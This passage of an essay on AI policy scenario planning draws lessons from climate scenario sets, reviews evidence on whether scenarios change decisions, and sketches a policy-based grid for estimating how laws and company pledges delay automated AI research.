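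Schneider was right that readers supply their own probabilities when none are given. One natural way to do this is to give every scenario the same weight, which works badly because the number of scenarios of each kind reflects what researchers wanted to learn. Three of the seven scenarios in the CMIP7 table end below 2°C, so a reader who weighted them equally would put the chance of staying below 2°C at 3/7, or 43%. But the modellers included three low scenarios to study different routes to a low temperature. If they had included only one, the same reasoning would give 1/5, or 20%, even though the real chance would be the same.

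In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that a detailed storyline leaves readers overconfident because it makes one future easier to imagine and others harder. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. They preferred probabilities for ranges of outcomes. A range can have a meaningful probability, whereas the chance that emissions in 2050 will be exactly 30 gigatonnes is practically zero.

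Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest set of climate scenarios, considered assigning probabilities and decided against it. They accept that recent attempts at probabilistic emissions projections offer valuable insights, but such projections need subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share, so they leave the likelihoods for others to study. They still make rough judgements of likelihood without numbers. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those between.

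The Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its AI scenarios, but it had to decide which outcomes were plausible enough to include. That decision is a judgement about probability, and publishing even a rough version of it would let readers challenge it.

Climate modellers are much more willing to give probabilities for the warming that would follow from a given emissions path. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C. In the notation used earlier, this is P(outcome | policy), which modellers can check against physics and past temperatures. P(policy) depends on elections, lobbying and wars, on which climate scientists have no special authority.

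Probabilities might not have prevented many of the misreadings. RCP8.5's developers knew that it came from the top of the range, and the AI 2027 team had published its forecasts for different dates in a supplement, but this information wasn't repeated when the scenarios were. Readers may also struggle with percentages. In the Paris experiment, only 18% of people gave the four temperature ranges probabilities that added up to 100%. A probability is most likely to help if it appears wherever the scenario's name does, including on the chart that journalists copy.

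### An average that matches none of the scenarios

Once a set has probabilities, someone will multiply them out and quote a single expected value, which can mislead in its own way. Take an invented country whose forecasters estimate how many serious AI accidents it will have in 2030 under three policy baselines:

| Policy baseline | Accidents in 2030 | Chance of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Laws now in force | 40 | 45% |
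| Reporting bill now before parliament also passes | 30 | 10% |
| Parliament requires a licence for all advanced AI | 4 | 45% |

The weighted average is 0.45 × 40 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.45 × 4 = 22.8, or about 23 accidents. This average doesn't show that the number depends on one decision by parliament, and none of the three policies leads to a number close to 23. An emergency service that hires enough staff for 23 accidents will be badly short of people if parliament doesn't require licences, and will have nearly six times the staff it needs if parliament does. It would do better to prepare for 4 accidents and arrange to expand quickly, or to wait for the vote.

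The 45% for licensing is also a forecast of what legislators will do, and legislators read forecasts. Suppose that each accident they expect adds two percentage points to the chance that they pass the licensing law. Let q be that chance, and keep the reporting bill at 10%. The expected number of accidents is then

E = 40 × (0.9 − q) + 30 × 0.1 + 4q = 39 − 36q

If the forecasters start by assuming an 11% chance that legislators will require licences, they will publish an estimate of 35 accidents. That estimate alarms the legislators, who become 70% likely to require licences, and the expected number of accidents falls to about 14. If the forecasters then publish 14 as a correction, the legislators relax, the chance of licensing falls to 28%, and the expected number rises to 29.

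With these numbers, only one estimate stays true after publication. It must satisfy both E = 39 − 36q and q = 0.02E, which gives q ≈ 45% and E ≈ 23, the figures in the table. To find it, the forecasters had to know how strongly legislators would react, and no real forecaster knows that with any precision.

An insurer who has to set premiums before the vote needs the probability of each scenario, even a rough one. She should ask for the probabilities alongside the three accident figures rather than a single average, because a 45% chance of 40 accidents and a 45% chance of 4 require a different policy, and a larger reserve, than 23 accidents for certain.

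## Do these scenarios change what policymakers attend to or decide?

A minister can read a scenario and forget it, or quote one she has never opened. It may lead her to raise a new question in cabinet and still leave her final choice as it would have been. Someone who calls a scenario set "influential" may mean any of these things. An interview can show that she read it, and a search of speeches and official papers can show that she cited it. To show that it changed what her colleagues discuss, a researcher needs records from before and after. To show that it changed a decision, he needs to know what she would have decided without it:

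influence = decision with the scenarios − decision without them

Nobody can observe the same decision made both with and without a scenario, so there is much more evidence that policymakers read and cite scenarios than that they act on them.

### Reviews of scenario use in government

*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a European Environment Agency review by RAND researchers, found 52 studies that evaluated scenarios rather than just describing them. It concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. The only study that measured organisations' performance found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits, but this may be because successful firms have more time for long-term planning.

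A comparison of four exercises on global environmental change suggested that people mostly used climate scenarios for further modelling, although the scenarios could also help frame public debate. In a series of workshops, policymakers and practitioners reviewed foresight work and found that it had limited relevance to practical decisions. Axel Volkery, who managed the review for the agency, and his colleague Teresa Ribeiro similarly concluded in a journal article that year that governments used scenarios more to raise issues early on than to choose between policies.

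One reason, according to the review, is that a government's scenario planners may have no single client and a dozen departments with a stake in the result, whereas a company's planners work for its board. Another is that managers sometimes reject a scenario that shows a threat they have no workable response to. A ministry might well reject a scenario in which AI escapes human control for the same reason.

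Some governments consult scenarios routinely. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) describes their use in the Netherlands as relatively well institutionalised, for example in national water management. Routine use ensures that officials read the scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios change decisions, such as how high to build dikes.

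The evidence has improved only a little since 2009. According to *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023), planners have at least 23 ways of building scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them.

### Experts who changed their minds

The best test with practitioners comes from American freight transport. For *Effect of scenario planning on field experts’ judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at three public agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies picked company heads, transport executives, government planners and others for their knowledge of the region, and told them that their answers would inform the region's plans.

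A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of shippers, carriers and officials in every group. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

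At a state transport department, the researchers could compare 343 judgements from before and after experts used a scenario. In 189 of them (55%), the expert had changed the recommendation, the level of confidence or both. Recommendations in favour of investing fell from 274 to 249. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed (69%), but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. Experts generally became keener on investments that did well in their scenario and less keen on those that did badly.

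The two percentages overstate the effect of the scenarios, because people who answer the same question twice in one week often give different answers anyway. There was no control group to measure this, since the agencies needed every expert's advice. The direction of the changes is more convincing evidence, because random changes wouldn't follow the scenario. But the groups themselves voted on how well an investment did in a scenario, so one persuasive colleague could have swayed both the vote and the answers afterwards.

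If experts move towards whatever suits the scenario they are given, whoever provides the scenarios has some influence over them. Using several scenarios seems to help, since the experts preferred more flexible ways of investing afterwards. These results concern advice, however, and an agency could collect that advice without changing what it builds.

### Where the 35% target came from

In the IEA's latest net-zero scenario, electricity supplies 35% of the world's final energy use in 2035, up from 23% in 2025. That is also the goal of a pledge that Turkey promoted in November 2026 as president of COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya. The match looks like a clear case of a scenario shaping policy, so the order of events matters:

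| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The IEA lists 35% by 2035 as a benchmark for carrying out the goals of COP28 |
| May 2026 | The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) gives the same figure in its revised 1.5°C scenario |
| 9 June 2026 | The COP31 presidency launches the target |
| 19 November 2026 | The IEA publishes the *World Energy Outlook 2026* |
| 22 November 2026 | The talks end without an overall agreement |

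The 2026 *Outlook* came too late to be the source, but the number predates the pledge. It appears in the IEA's *COP28 set an ambitious course correction for the global energy sector*, a summary of the 2024 report on what governments would have to do to keep the promises they had made in Dubai. That report came out before Turkey won the right to host COP31. pv magazine's *IRENA proposes global electrification target of 35% by 2035* (2026) reported the second figure less than three weeks before the launch. The second figure is weaker evidence of influence because the presidency was already working with IRENA on electrification, according to its press release on allAfrica (2026).

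Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who presided over the talks, told Carbon Brief that the target rested on analysis by the two agencies and that its level "was not chosen politically" (Evans, 2026, *COP31 president says electrification is ‘surest way to protect citizens’*). The IEA also traces the goal to its 2024 report. Both benefit from this account, which makes Kurum's target sound more scientific and gives the agency credit, but the dates support it.

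A model may have set the level of Turkey's target, but somebody still had to choose electricity as the number to campaign on. The same list of benchmarks includes a fivefold increase in the world's renewable capacity by 2035, a 1.8-fold expansion of nuclear power and 55 million kilometres of new or modernised power lines. The IEA also called for clear policies on moving away from fossil fuels and warned that the Dubai goals were "not a menu". Turkey picked the electricity benchmark, which made a good slogan, "35 by 35", and didn't mention oil.

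The target reached the final draft of the main decision, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, though negotiators had removed an earlier link to the goals for renewables and efficiency. Countries then failed to agree on the text, mainly because of fossil fuels and climate finance. Around 90 countries still back the voluntary pledge, the Cyprus Mail's *COP31* (2026) reports. India was not among them when the *Outlook* came out.

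The IEA's figure changed what diplomats discussed, and about 90 governments signed up to it. Whether it will change how much electricity anyone uses is much less certain. Birol told Evans that the Hormuz crisis was "turbocharging" electrification even though the talks had not adopted the goal, and governments that import oil had good reason to electrify without a pledge. Under stated policies, electricity's share rises to 29% in 2035, half the 12-point increase the pledge requires. That 29% should rise in later editions if governments now pass laws to keep their word, but it would also rise if they passed the same laws out of fear of another oil shock.

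The IEA has a stake in the result, so someone else should evaluate this. It supplied the analysis, and Free Press Journal's *COP31 Climate Summit* reports that it will also lead the tracking of progress and act as secretariat to the board that runs the new electrification forum.

### Stress tests for banks

Financial supervisors, unlike the IEA, can order people to use a scenario. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 2017, has published climate scenarios since 2020. Its set separates Current Policies from Nationally Determined Contributions, in which governments also carry out the policies they have pledged, and from Net Zero 2050. In another scenario, Delayed Transition, governments wait until 2030 and then act abruptly.

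The Bank of England built three scenarios on this set and asked Britain's largest banks and insurers to estimate their losses under each. In May 2022 it reported that climate risks could reduce these firms' annual profits by 10 to 15% on average, and that early action would cost least overall. The European Central Bank examined 104 banks the same year and found that about 60% had no system for testing themselves against climate risk. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve had the six largest American banks compare their loans under the Current Policies and Net Zero 2050 scenarios.

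None of the three exercises used the losses to set how much capital a bank must hold, the decision that would have hurt banks. The changes were mostly inside the banks, which had to collect data on their borrowers' emissions and buildings and learn to model the risks. Much of that effect came from the supervisor's order, and banks might have done the same work with a quite different set of scenarios. The exercises give little sign that the gap between current policies and net zero led a bank to refuse a loan.

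Their position also depended on politics. The Federal Reserve left the network in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

The banking example suggests an easy way to get AI scenarios read. A regulator could require AI developers or hospitals to report how their plans would fare under each policy baseline. The regulator would then know that they had done the exercise, but not whether they had taken it seriously.

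### AI scenarios in government

The British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes in the foreword to the 2026 AI scenarios that officials have used the earlier set "across government" to stress-test policies. The Government Office for Science says the scenarios are in regular demand. Both claims come from the scenarios' publisher, and neither includes the name of a department that used them or a policy that changed.

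The health department's adaptation of the set is better evidence that scenarios can change what policymakers attend to. Staff would have had to read the scenarios to adapt them, and the new version, built around the health and care system, gave the department different questions to discuss. The adaptation doesn't show whether any hospital bought or rejected an AI system as a result.

Guidance on using scenarios is easier to find than evidence of their results. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six exercises that the office recommends, including stress-testing a plan and deciding what to measure to tell which scenario is unfolding. A team that followed this advice would produce a list of the plan's failures and a revised plan. If departments published even a few of these documents, outsiders could begin to judge whether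 the scenarios influence policy.

The evidence from the United States concerns one reader, Vice President JD Vance. Axios reports that he read AI 2027, and he said so himself in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if things went wrong, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would not pause too.

AI 2027 could have given him that worry, because competition with China is central to its race ending. But many people in Washington held the same view long before the scenario appeared. Even when a politician has read it, we can't predict which policy they will favor. It was written to warn against a race, but a reader it convinces that superintelligence is close may conclude that America has to get there first.

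In July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. It is hard to tell whether AI 2027 contributed to this change. AI systems had become far more capable in the 15 months since the scenario was published, and officials could see that without having heard of it.

### What a scenario set leaves out

Scenarios may also do harm by keeping attention on the factors they vary. The European Environment Agency's review describes a study of 20 sets of American national security scenarios, carried out before the attacks of September 2001. All of them tended to extend the worries of the day and rarely considered anything startling. Another study examined how 22 scenario exercises handled sudden breaks with the past, and found that none of those built on a formal model included any surprises.

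Policy baselines can miss possible outcomes because forecasters can calculate results only for what their models contain. Planners who work without a model can make a similar mistake by discarding combinations that seem illogical but could happen.

*A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball (2021)* argues that any bias in well-known energy scenarios can spread, because researchers often borrow their assumptions to make their own work look more legitimate. Policymakers may then mistake agreement between studies that share assumptions for independent confirmation. The paper also argues that governments and investors treat scenarios as predictions whatever the publisher says, so the *World Energy Outlook* would influence the energy system it describes. This argument rests on how people use scenarios, and the influence it describes is also difficult to measure.

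In finance, critics of the scenarios objected most to the omission of physical damage. British actuaries warned in 2023 that the climate models behind many financial firms' scenarios left out tipping points, such as the collapse of ice sheets, and so underestimated the cost of a much hotter world. A bank could therefore compare three climate policies carefully and still learn very little about the worst result of choosing badly.

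The British government hopes that departments will treat its AI scenarios as a "shared baseline". This would stop departments from planning for incompatible futures, but they would also all miss the same things. Officials using a technology-based set may forget that they can change the speed of AI progress by law, while those using a policy-based set may spend months comparing two bills that a new kind of AI makes irrelevant.

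The 35% target is a poor example of narrowing. Diplomats did concentrate on that single number, but the IEA had also published figures for coal, oil and gas, which governments ignored because they disagreed about fossil fuels. The freight experts are some evidence against narrowing, since they became more interested in flexible options after working through the whole set. On balance, narrowing seems a real risk when everyone uses one set, and a smaller one when officials work through several scenarios and then ask what is missing.

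### How to tell influence from convenient citation

Politicians who already want a policy will look for a scenario that supports it. If researchers only count citations, these politicians will seem to be the most influenced by the scenario. To detect this, researchers have to record which policies the politicians wanted before they saw it.

*Evaluating effects of scenario planning* argues that evaluators face much the same problems as medical researchers and can borrow their methods. The most obvious is the randomised trial. Suppose several governments enrol policy teams that must each choose, within a year, between options for regulating or using AI. Every team first records its preferred option. An independent panel identifies which option performs best across the scenario set and keeps the answer sealed. Half the teams, chosen by lottery, then attend a one-day workshop with the scenarios,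 while the other half attend an equally long workshop with the same facts about AI but no scenarios.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Team's first preference | Chose the panel's option after seeing scenarios | Chose it without seeing them | Cited the scenarios, if shown them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the panel's | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Different | 30% | 10% | 25% |

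Most teams that already agreed with the panel cited the scenarios, but the scenarios made no difference to what those teams chose. The scenarios did influence teams that had initially wanted something else, raising the share that chose the panel's option by 20 percentage points. If that share had been 10% both with and without the scenarios, the scenarios would have had no influence on these teams' choices, however often teams cited them.

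Such a trial needs a lot of teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of initially disagreeing teams in each half must be about

n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.2² ≈ 59

If a third of all teams start out disagreeing with the panel, the trial needs 59 × 2 × 3 = 354 teams. No government makes that many major decisions about AI in a year. The researchers would have to include smaller decisions, such as purchasing rules and training budgets, or ask each team about several options, as Phadnis and colleagues did. Several answers from one team give less information than the same number from separate teams, because one team's answers tend to be correlated.

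Derbyshire and colleagues discuss the more basic objection that experiments remove the complexity that drives real organisations. They think experiments are still worthwhile, partly because researchers can retest the same idea in different settings instead of expecting one result to hold everywhere. A trial with real decisions also keeps more of that complexity than one with students and invented sales figures.

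Once a report is published, officials in a trial's comparison group may read about the scenarios in a newspaper or hear about them from colleagues, which would make the measured effect too small. Governments could reduce this problem by running the trial before publication or by assigning whole departments to one group or the other, though assigning departments would leave fewer units to compare.

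The same trial could test whether scenarios narrow the range of risks and options that teams consider. Some teams would get scenarios that vary policy, and others would get scenarios that vary technology. Every team would list the risks and options it considered worth discussing before and after the workshop. Comparing the lists would show whether teams with policy scenarios stopped mentioning technical surprises, or teams with technology scenarios stopped proposing laws.

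Officials mostly write recommendations for ministers to decide on, and a minister can accept a recommendation in public and then do nothing about it. The researchers would therefore need to follow each case until a law took effect or the money was spent.

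## What would a policy-based scenario set for AI look like?

Existing AI scenario sets lack an inventory of measures, but by December 2026 there were enough laws, drafts and company promises to compile one. An analyst could use it to build a small scenario set much as the IEA builds its own. The analyst would also have to separate assumptions about policy from assumptions about the pace of AI progress, because that pace is much harder to predict than population or economic growth.

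### What should the scenarios measure?

A minister would probably want to know how many serious AI accidents to expect, but the laws meant to prevent accidents also make companies report them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027. So the number of known incidents could rise that month even if AI became safer.

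Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is easier to count but has become a poor guide to what a model can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress.

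Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI had published its own. Loss helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in ability.

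Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The share of research done by AI is close to what worries people about an intelligence explosion, but it can mislead. If agents run a thousand experiments that no person would have bothered with, the share goes up, but the company may need its human researchers as much as before.

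A date avoids that problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, so a scenario set can report when that level is reached. The worked example here counts the months from the cut-off date until some company has AI that can do all its AI research as well as the best people could. The analyst should say in advance who will decide whether this has happened, and by what test. Otherwise, two readers could look at the same system in 2028 and disagree about whether the scenario had come true.

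A date still doesn't capture some effects of policy. For example, a law that requires companies to protect their models from theft may make the world safer without delaying anything. A full set would need a second outcome, perhaps Anthropic's measure of oversight, but one outcome is enough to show the method.

### Sorting the measures

With a cut-off date of 5 December 2026, the inventory might look like this:

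| Measure | Status at the cut-off | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain uses of AI | In force; first bans since February 2025 | Current policies |
| EU duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Current policies |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Current policies |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted; start in January 2027 | Current policies, from then |
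| EU duties on high-risk systems | Enacted; start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Current policies, from then |
| EU guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft | Stated policies |
| Bills before the US Congress | Not passed | Stated policies, if credible |
| China's AI export controls | Draft | Stated policies, if credible |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Announced pledges |
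| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Announced; voluntary | Announced pledges |
| US–China agreement to halt dangerous AI development | Researchers' draft | Target |

The European dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note on the amendments that took effect in July. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. It had applied for only three days at the cut-off, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

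These European rules will probably do little to change the date when AI can take over AI research. The same may be true of the three American state laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A current-policies scenario can include a long list of laws and still give nearly the same date as a scenario without them. That result would be worth publishing, because a legislator who sees the list might assume that the laws have dealt with the problem.

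Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, so the analyst needs to check whether a bill is credible, perhaps by counting only those that have cleared a committee and have support in both parties. China's government doesn't have to win over an independent legislature, so its draft is more likely to take effect in roughly its present form. However, Chinese export controls would mostly affect who else gets the technology and would do little to slow the leading American companies.

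Proposals from outside government do not count as stated policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for a US law, including mandatory testing and a limit on how soon companies may use a new model to build the next one. The essay attracted a lot of attention, but it does not belong in the stated-policies scenario. If a senator introduced the proposal as a bill, it would move into that scenario, subject to the same check as any other.

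### Rules for doubtful cases

New York's law was due to take effect 27 days after the cut-off. The IEA puts carbon prices that are scheduled but not yet in force under stated policies. For AI, it seems better to include an enacted law in the baseline from its start date, because it will take effect without any further vote. Leaving out New York's rules until the next edition would make the baseline wrong almost at once.

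Start dates can change, however. The EU's duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed most of them by 16 months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave the EU more time. Lawyers writing in Legal 500 advise companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates this time. A forecaster can use the dates in the law and run a separate case with another delay.

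The scenario set also needs a rule for measures that expire. In the current-policies scenario, a measure would lapse on its legal end date. In the stated-policies scenario, the analyst could assume that a government will renew a law it has renewed before. A company's temporary measure would last only for the shortest period the company has promised.

A current-policies scenario also has to specify which systems each law covers. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, so a scenario that assumes the law covers all frontier models will overstate its effect. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. That threshold would cover a model trained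 with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the present law exempts.

The forecaster should also check that somebody can enforce the law. New York has an office to implement its act and has already opened a registration portal. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so $3 million is less than 0.6% of a covered company's revenue. The forecaster has to judge whether a fine that small changes behaviour, and should publish that judgement along with the result.

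Companies' voluntary promises are the hardest to assign to a scenario. An announced-pledges scenario assumes by definition that companies keep all of them, so the forecaster only has to decide what they mean. But some also belong in the stated-policies scenario. A reasonable test for including a promise is whether breaking it would harm the company and whether outsiders would notice.

Anthropic's measures do badly on this test. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The critic still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its October share filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement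 in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is some evidence for the delay, but it doesn't show that the company would do it again.

A safety framework that a company publishes under state law is partly a promise and partly a legal duty. New York will require large developers to maintain a framework and review it every year, but they can rewrite it. The requirement to have a framework therefore belongs in the current-policies scenario, and most of what the company promises in it belongs in the announced-pledges scenario.

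### How climate researchers separate policy from everything else

Climate researchers had a similar problem. Future emissions depend on climate policy, but also on population, wealth and technology. To separate policy from these other factors, they combined two sets of scenarios into a grid.

The columns of the grid are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how the world might develop without new climate policy. In SSP1, countries cooperate and use resources carefully. SSP2 continues past trends. In SSP3, rival countries turn inward, and the population exceeds 12 billion by 2100. SSP4 is a very unequal world, and SSP5 is a rich one that runs on fossil fuels.

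The rows come from the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), the set that includes RCP8.5. Each RCP is named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap at the end of the century. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines development that follows past trends with a limit of 4.5 watts per square metre on the extra energy.

Modellers then work out what climate policy would bring a given SSP down to a given row of the grid. Limiting the extra energy to 2.6 watts takes fairly modest carbon prices in SSP1 and much higher ones in SSP5. In SSP3, modellers found no way to do it, so that cell is empty. Only SSP5 produced enough emissions to reach 8.5 watts without climate policy, so several cells in that row are empty too.

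This arrangement shows that the same climate target can be cheap to meet in one scenario and impossible to meet in another. It also stops people from crediting climate policy with a fall in emissions that came from slower population growth.

For AI, the pace of technical progress can take the place of the SSPs. The analyst has to define each pace as the speed at which AI would advance if policy stayed as it was at the cut-off. If "slow" referred to AI's actual speed instead, a treaty that slowed AI would move the world from the fast column to the slow one, and the grid would show no policy effect.

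Forecasters often leave unclear which policies they assume. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if it had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and he adds that the dates will be later if companies or governments limit progress. His 2028 forecast belongs in the current-policies row of a scenario grid. His 2027 forecast may already include some chance of a slowdown, so it doesn't clearly belong in any row.

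### A worked grid

Suppose the analyst defines three paces. In the slow column, AI's help with research levels off soon after the cut-off. In the middle column, it keeps growing as it has recently. In the fast column, every improvement speeds up the next one. The rows add one kind of measure at a time. All the numbers are invented, and they give the months from 5 December 2026 until AI can do all of a company's AI research:

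| Policy baseline | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted laws only | 60 | 24 | 10 |
| Formal proposals also pass | 65 | 27 | 10 |
| Companies also keep their promises | 71 | 31 | 12 |

To find a policy effect, read down one column. Write T(policy, pace) for the number of months in a cell. In the middle column, the combined effect of the proposals and promises is

T(promises kept, middle) − T(enacted laws, middle) = 31 − 24 = 7 months

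The proposals account for three of those seven months and the company promises for four. The pace of progress is the same in all three cells, so none of the seven months comes from a technology effect like the one in the IEA's figures.

Comparing cells diagonally is misleading because both the policy assumption and the speed of progress change. The milestone arrives after 60 months with enacted laws and slow progress, but after 12 months if companies keep their promises and progress is fast. A reader might wrongly conclude that the promises brought the date forward by four years.

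In the fast column, the proposals add nothing because the example assumes they take effect in month 12, two months after the milestone. The EU's actual high-risk duties have the same problem, since they start almost exactly a year after the cut-off. Company promises can begin at once, so they still have a small effect. A legislator who thinks fast progress is likely should care about a bill's start date at least as much as its contents.

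Readers can also use the grid to calculate the two gaps. Suppose governments wanted at least 60 months for safety research, another invented figure. In the middle column, the implementation gap is 7 months and the ambition gap is 60 − 31 = 29 months. In the fast column, the implementation gap is 2 months and the ambition gap is 48 months. In the slow column, enacted laws already give 60 months, so the world meets the target without further action.

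A target scenario would start from the 60 months in each column and work back to the policies needed to reach it. In the fast-progress column, nothing in the first three rows comes close to 60 months, and reaching it would probably require something like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. As with the SSPs, how much policy a target requires depends on the column.

Forecasters could give probabilities for the columns but not the rows, since governments and companies choose the rows. If slow, middle and fast progress have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, the milestone has a 75% chance of arriving within 30 months under enacted laws, and a 25% chance if companies also keep their promises. A seven-month delay lowers the probability this much because each cell holds a single number, and the one in the middle column moves from just before month 30 to just after it. A real set would have a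 range in every cell, so the probability would fall much less.

### What do real estimates of policy effects look like?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough.

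The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the AI Futures Project's estimates of what this and related measures would achieve. The table sets them beside the delay in the project's Plan A:

| Measure | Delay | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
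| | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| New models wait 60–90 days | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| | About 3.5–5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Plan A | About 10 years | Superintelligence |

The six-week training delay slows progress by only about 6% of its own length, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and the company can start the delayed run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect a little. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, researchers are always working with AI that is two or three months old.

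Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, since six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals even if it barely changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

The estimates for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Lifland's estimate for a 14-day wait assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. His team's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and no legislature has passed it.

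Plan A's ten-year delay can't be compared with any of these, which are medians from a model, with wide uncertainty around them. The AI Futures Project chose the ten years as part of its story, then described what governments would have to do to achieve them. Plan A's delay is also measured to a different milestone from Anthropic's, so the ratio of ten years to two and a half days, about 1,500, doesn't show how much more effective Plan A would be. To compare the two policies, a scenario set would have to run both through the same model, at the same pace of progress, and measure the delay to the same event.

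Even a long delay might achieve little if companies used it badly. Anthropic says it will use its six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland's estimate covers only the time gained, not the value of that work.

### Can there be a target without an agreement?

Governments agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, but neither governments nor AI companies have agreed on anything comparable for AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to go further. Kaplan welcomes the idea but writes that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety, but according to Diario TI he gives no values for the thresholds.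 Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

These people disagree about what the target is for, as well as where to set it. Energy modellers didn't wait for agreement on a target. In 2008, seven years before the Paris Agreement, the IEA published two scenarios that limited greenhouse gases to different concentrations, and readers could compare what each would require. An AI set could do the same with three targets: one of five years for safety research, one based on monitoring, and one with no superintelligence until a treaty allows it. Each should carry the name of whoever proposed it, so that readers don't mistake it for an official goal. Seeing what each target requires might help governments agree on one.

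### Promises that nobody can check

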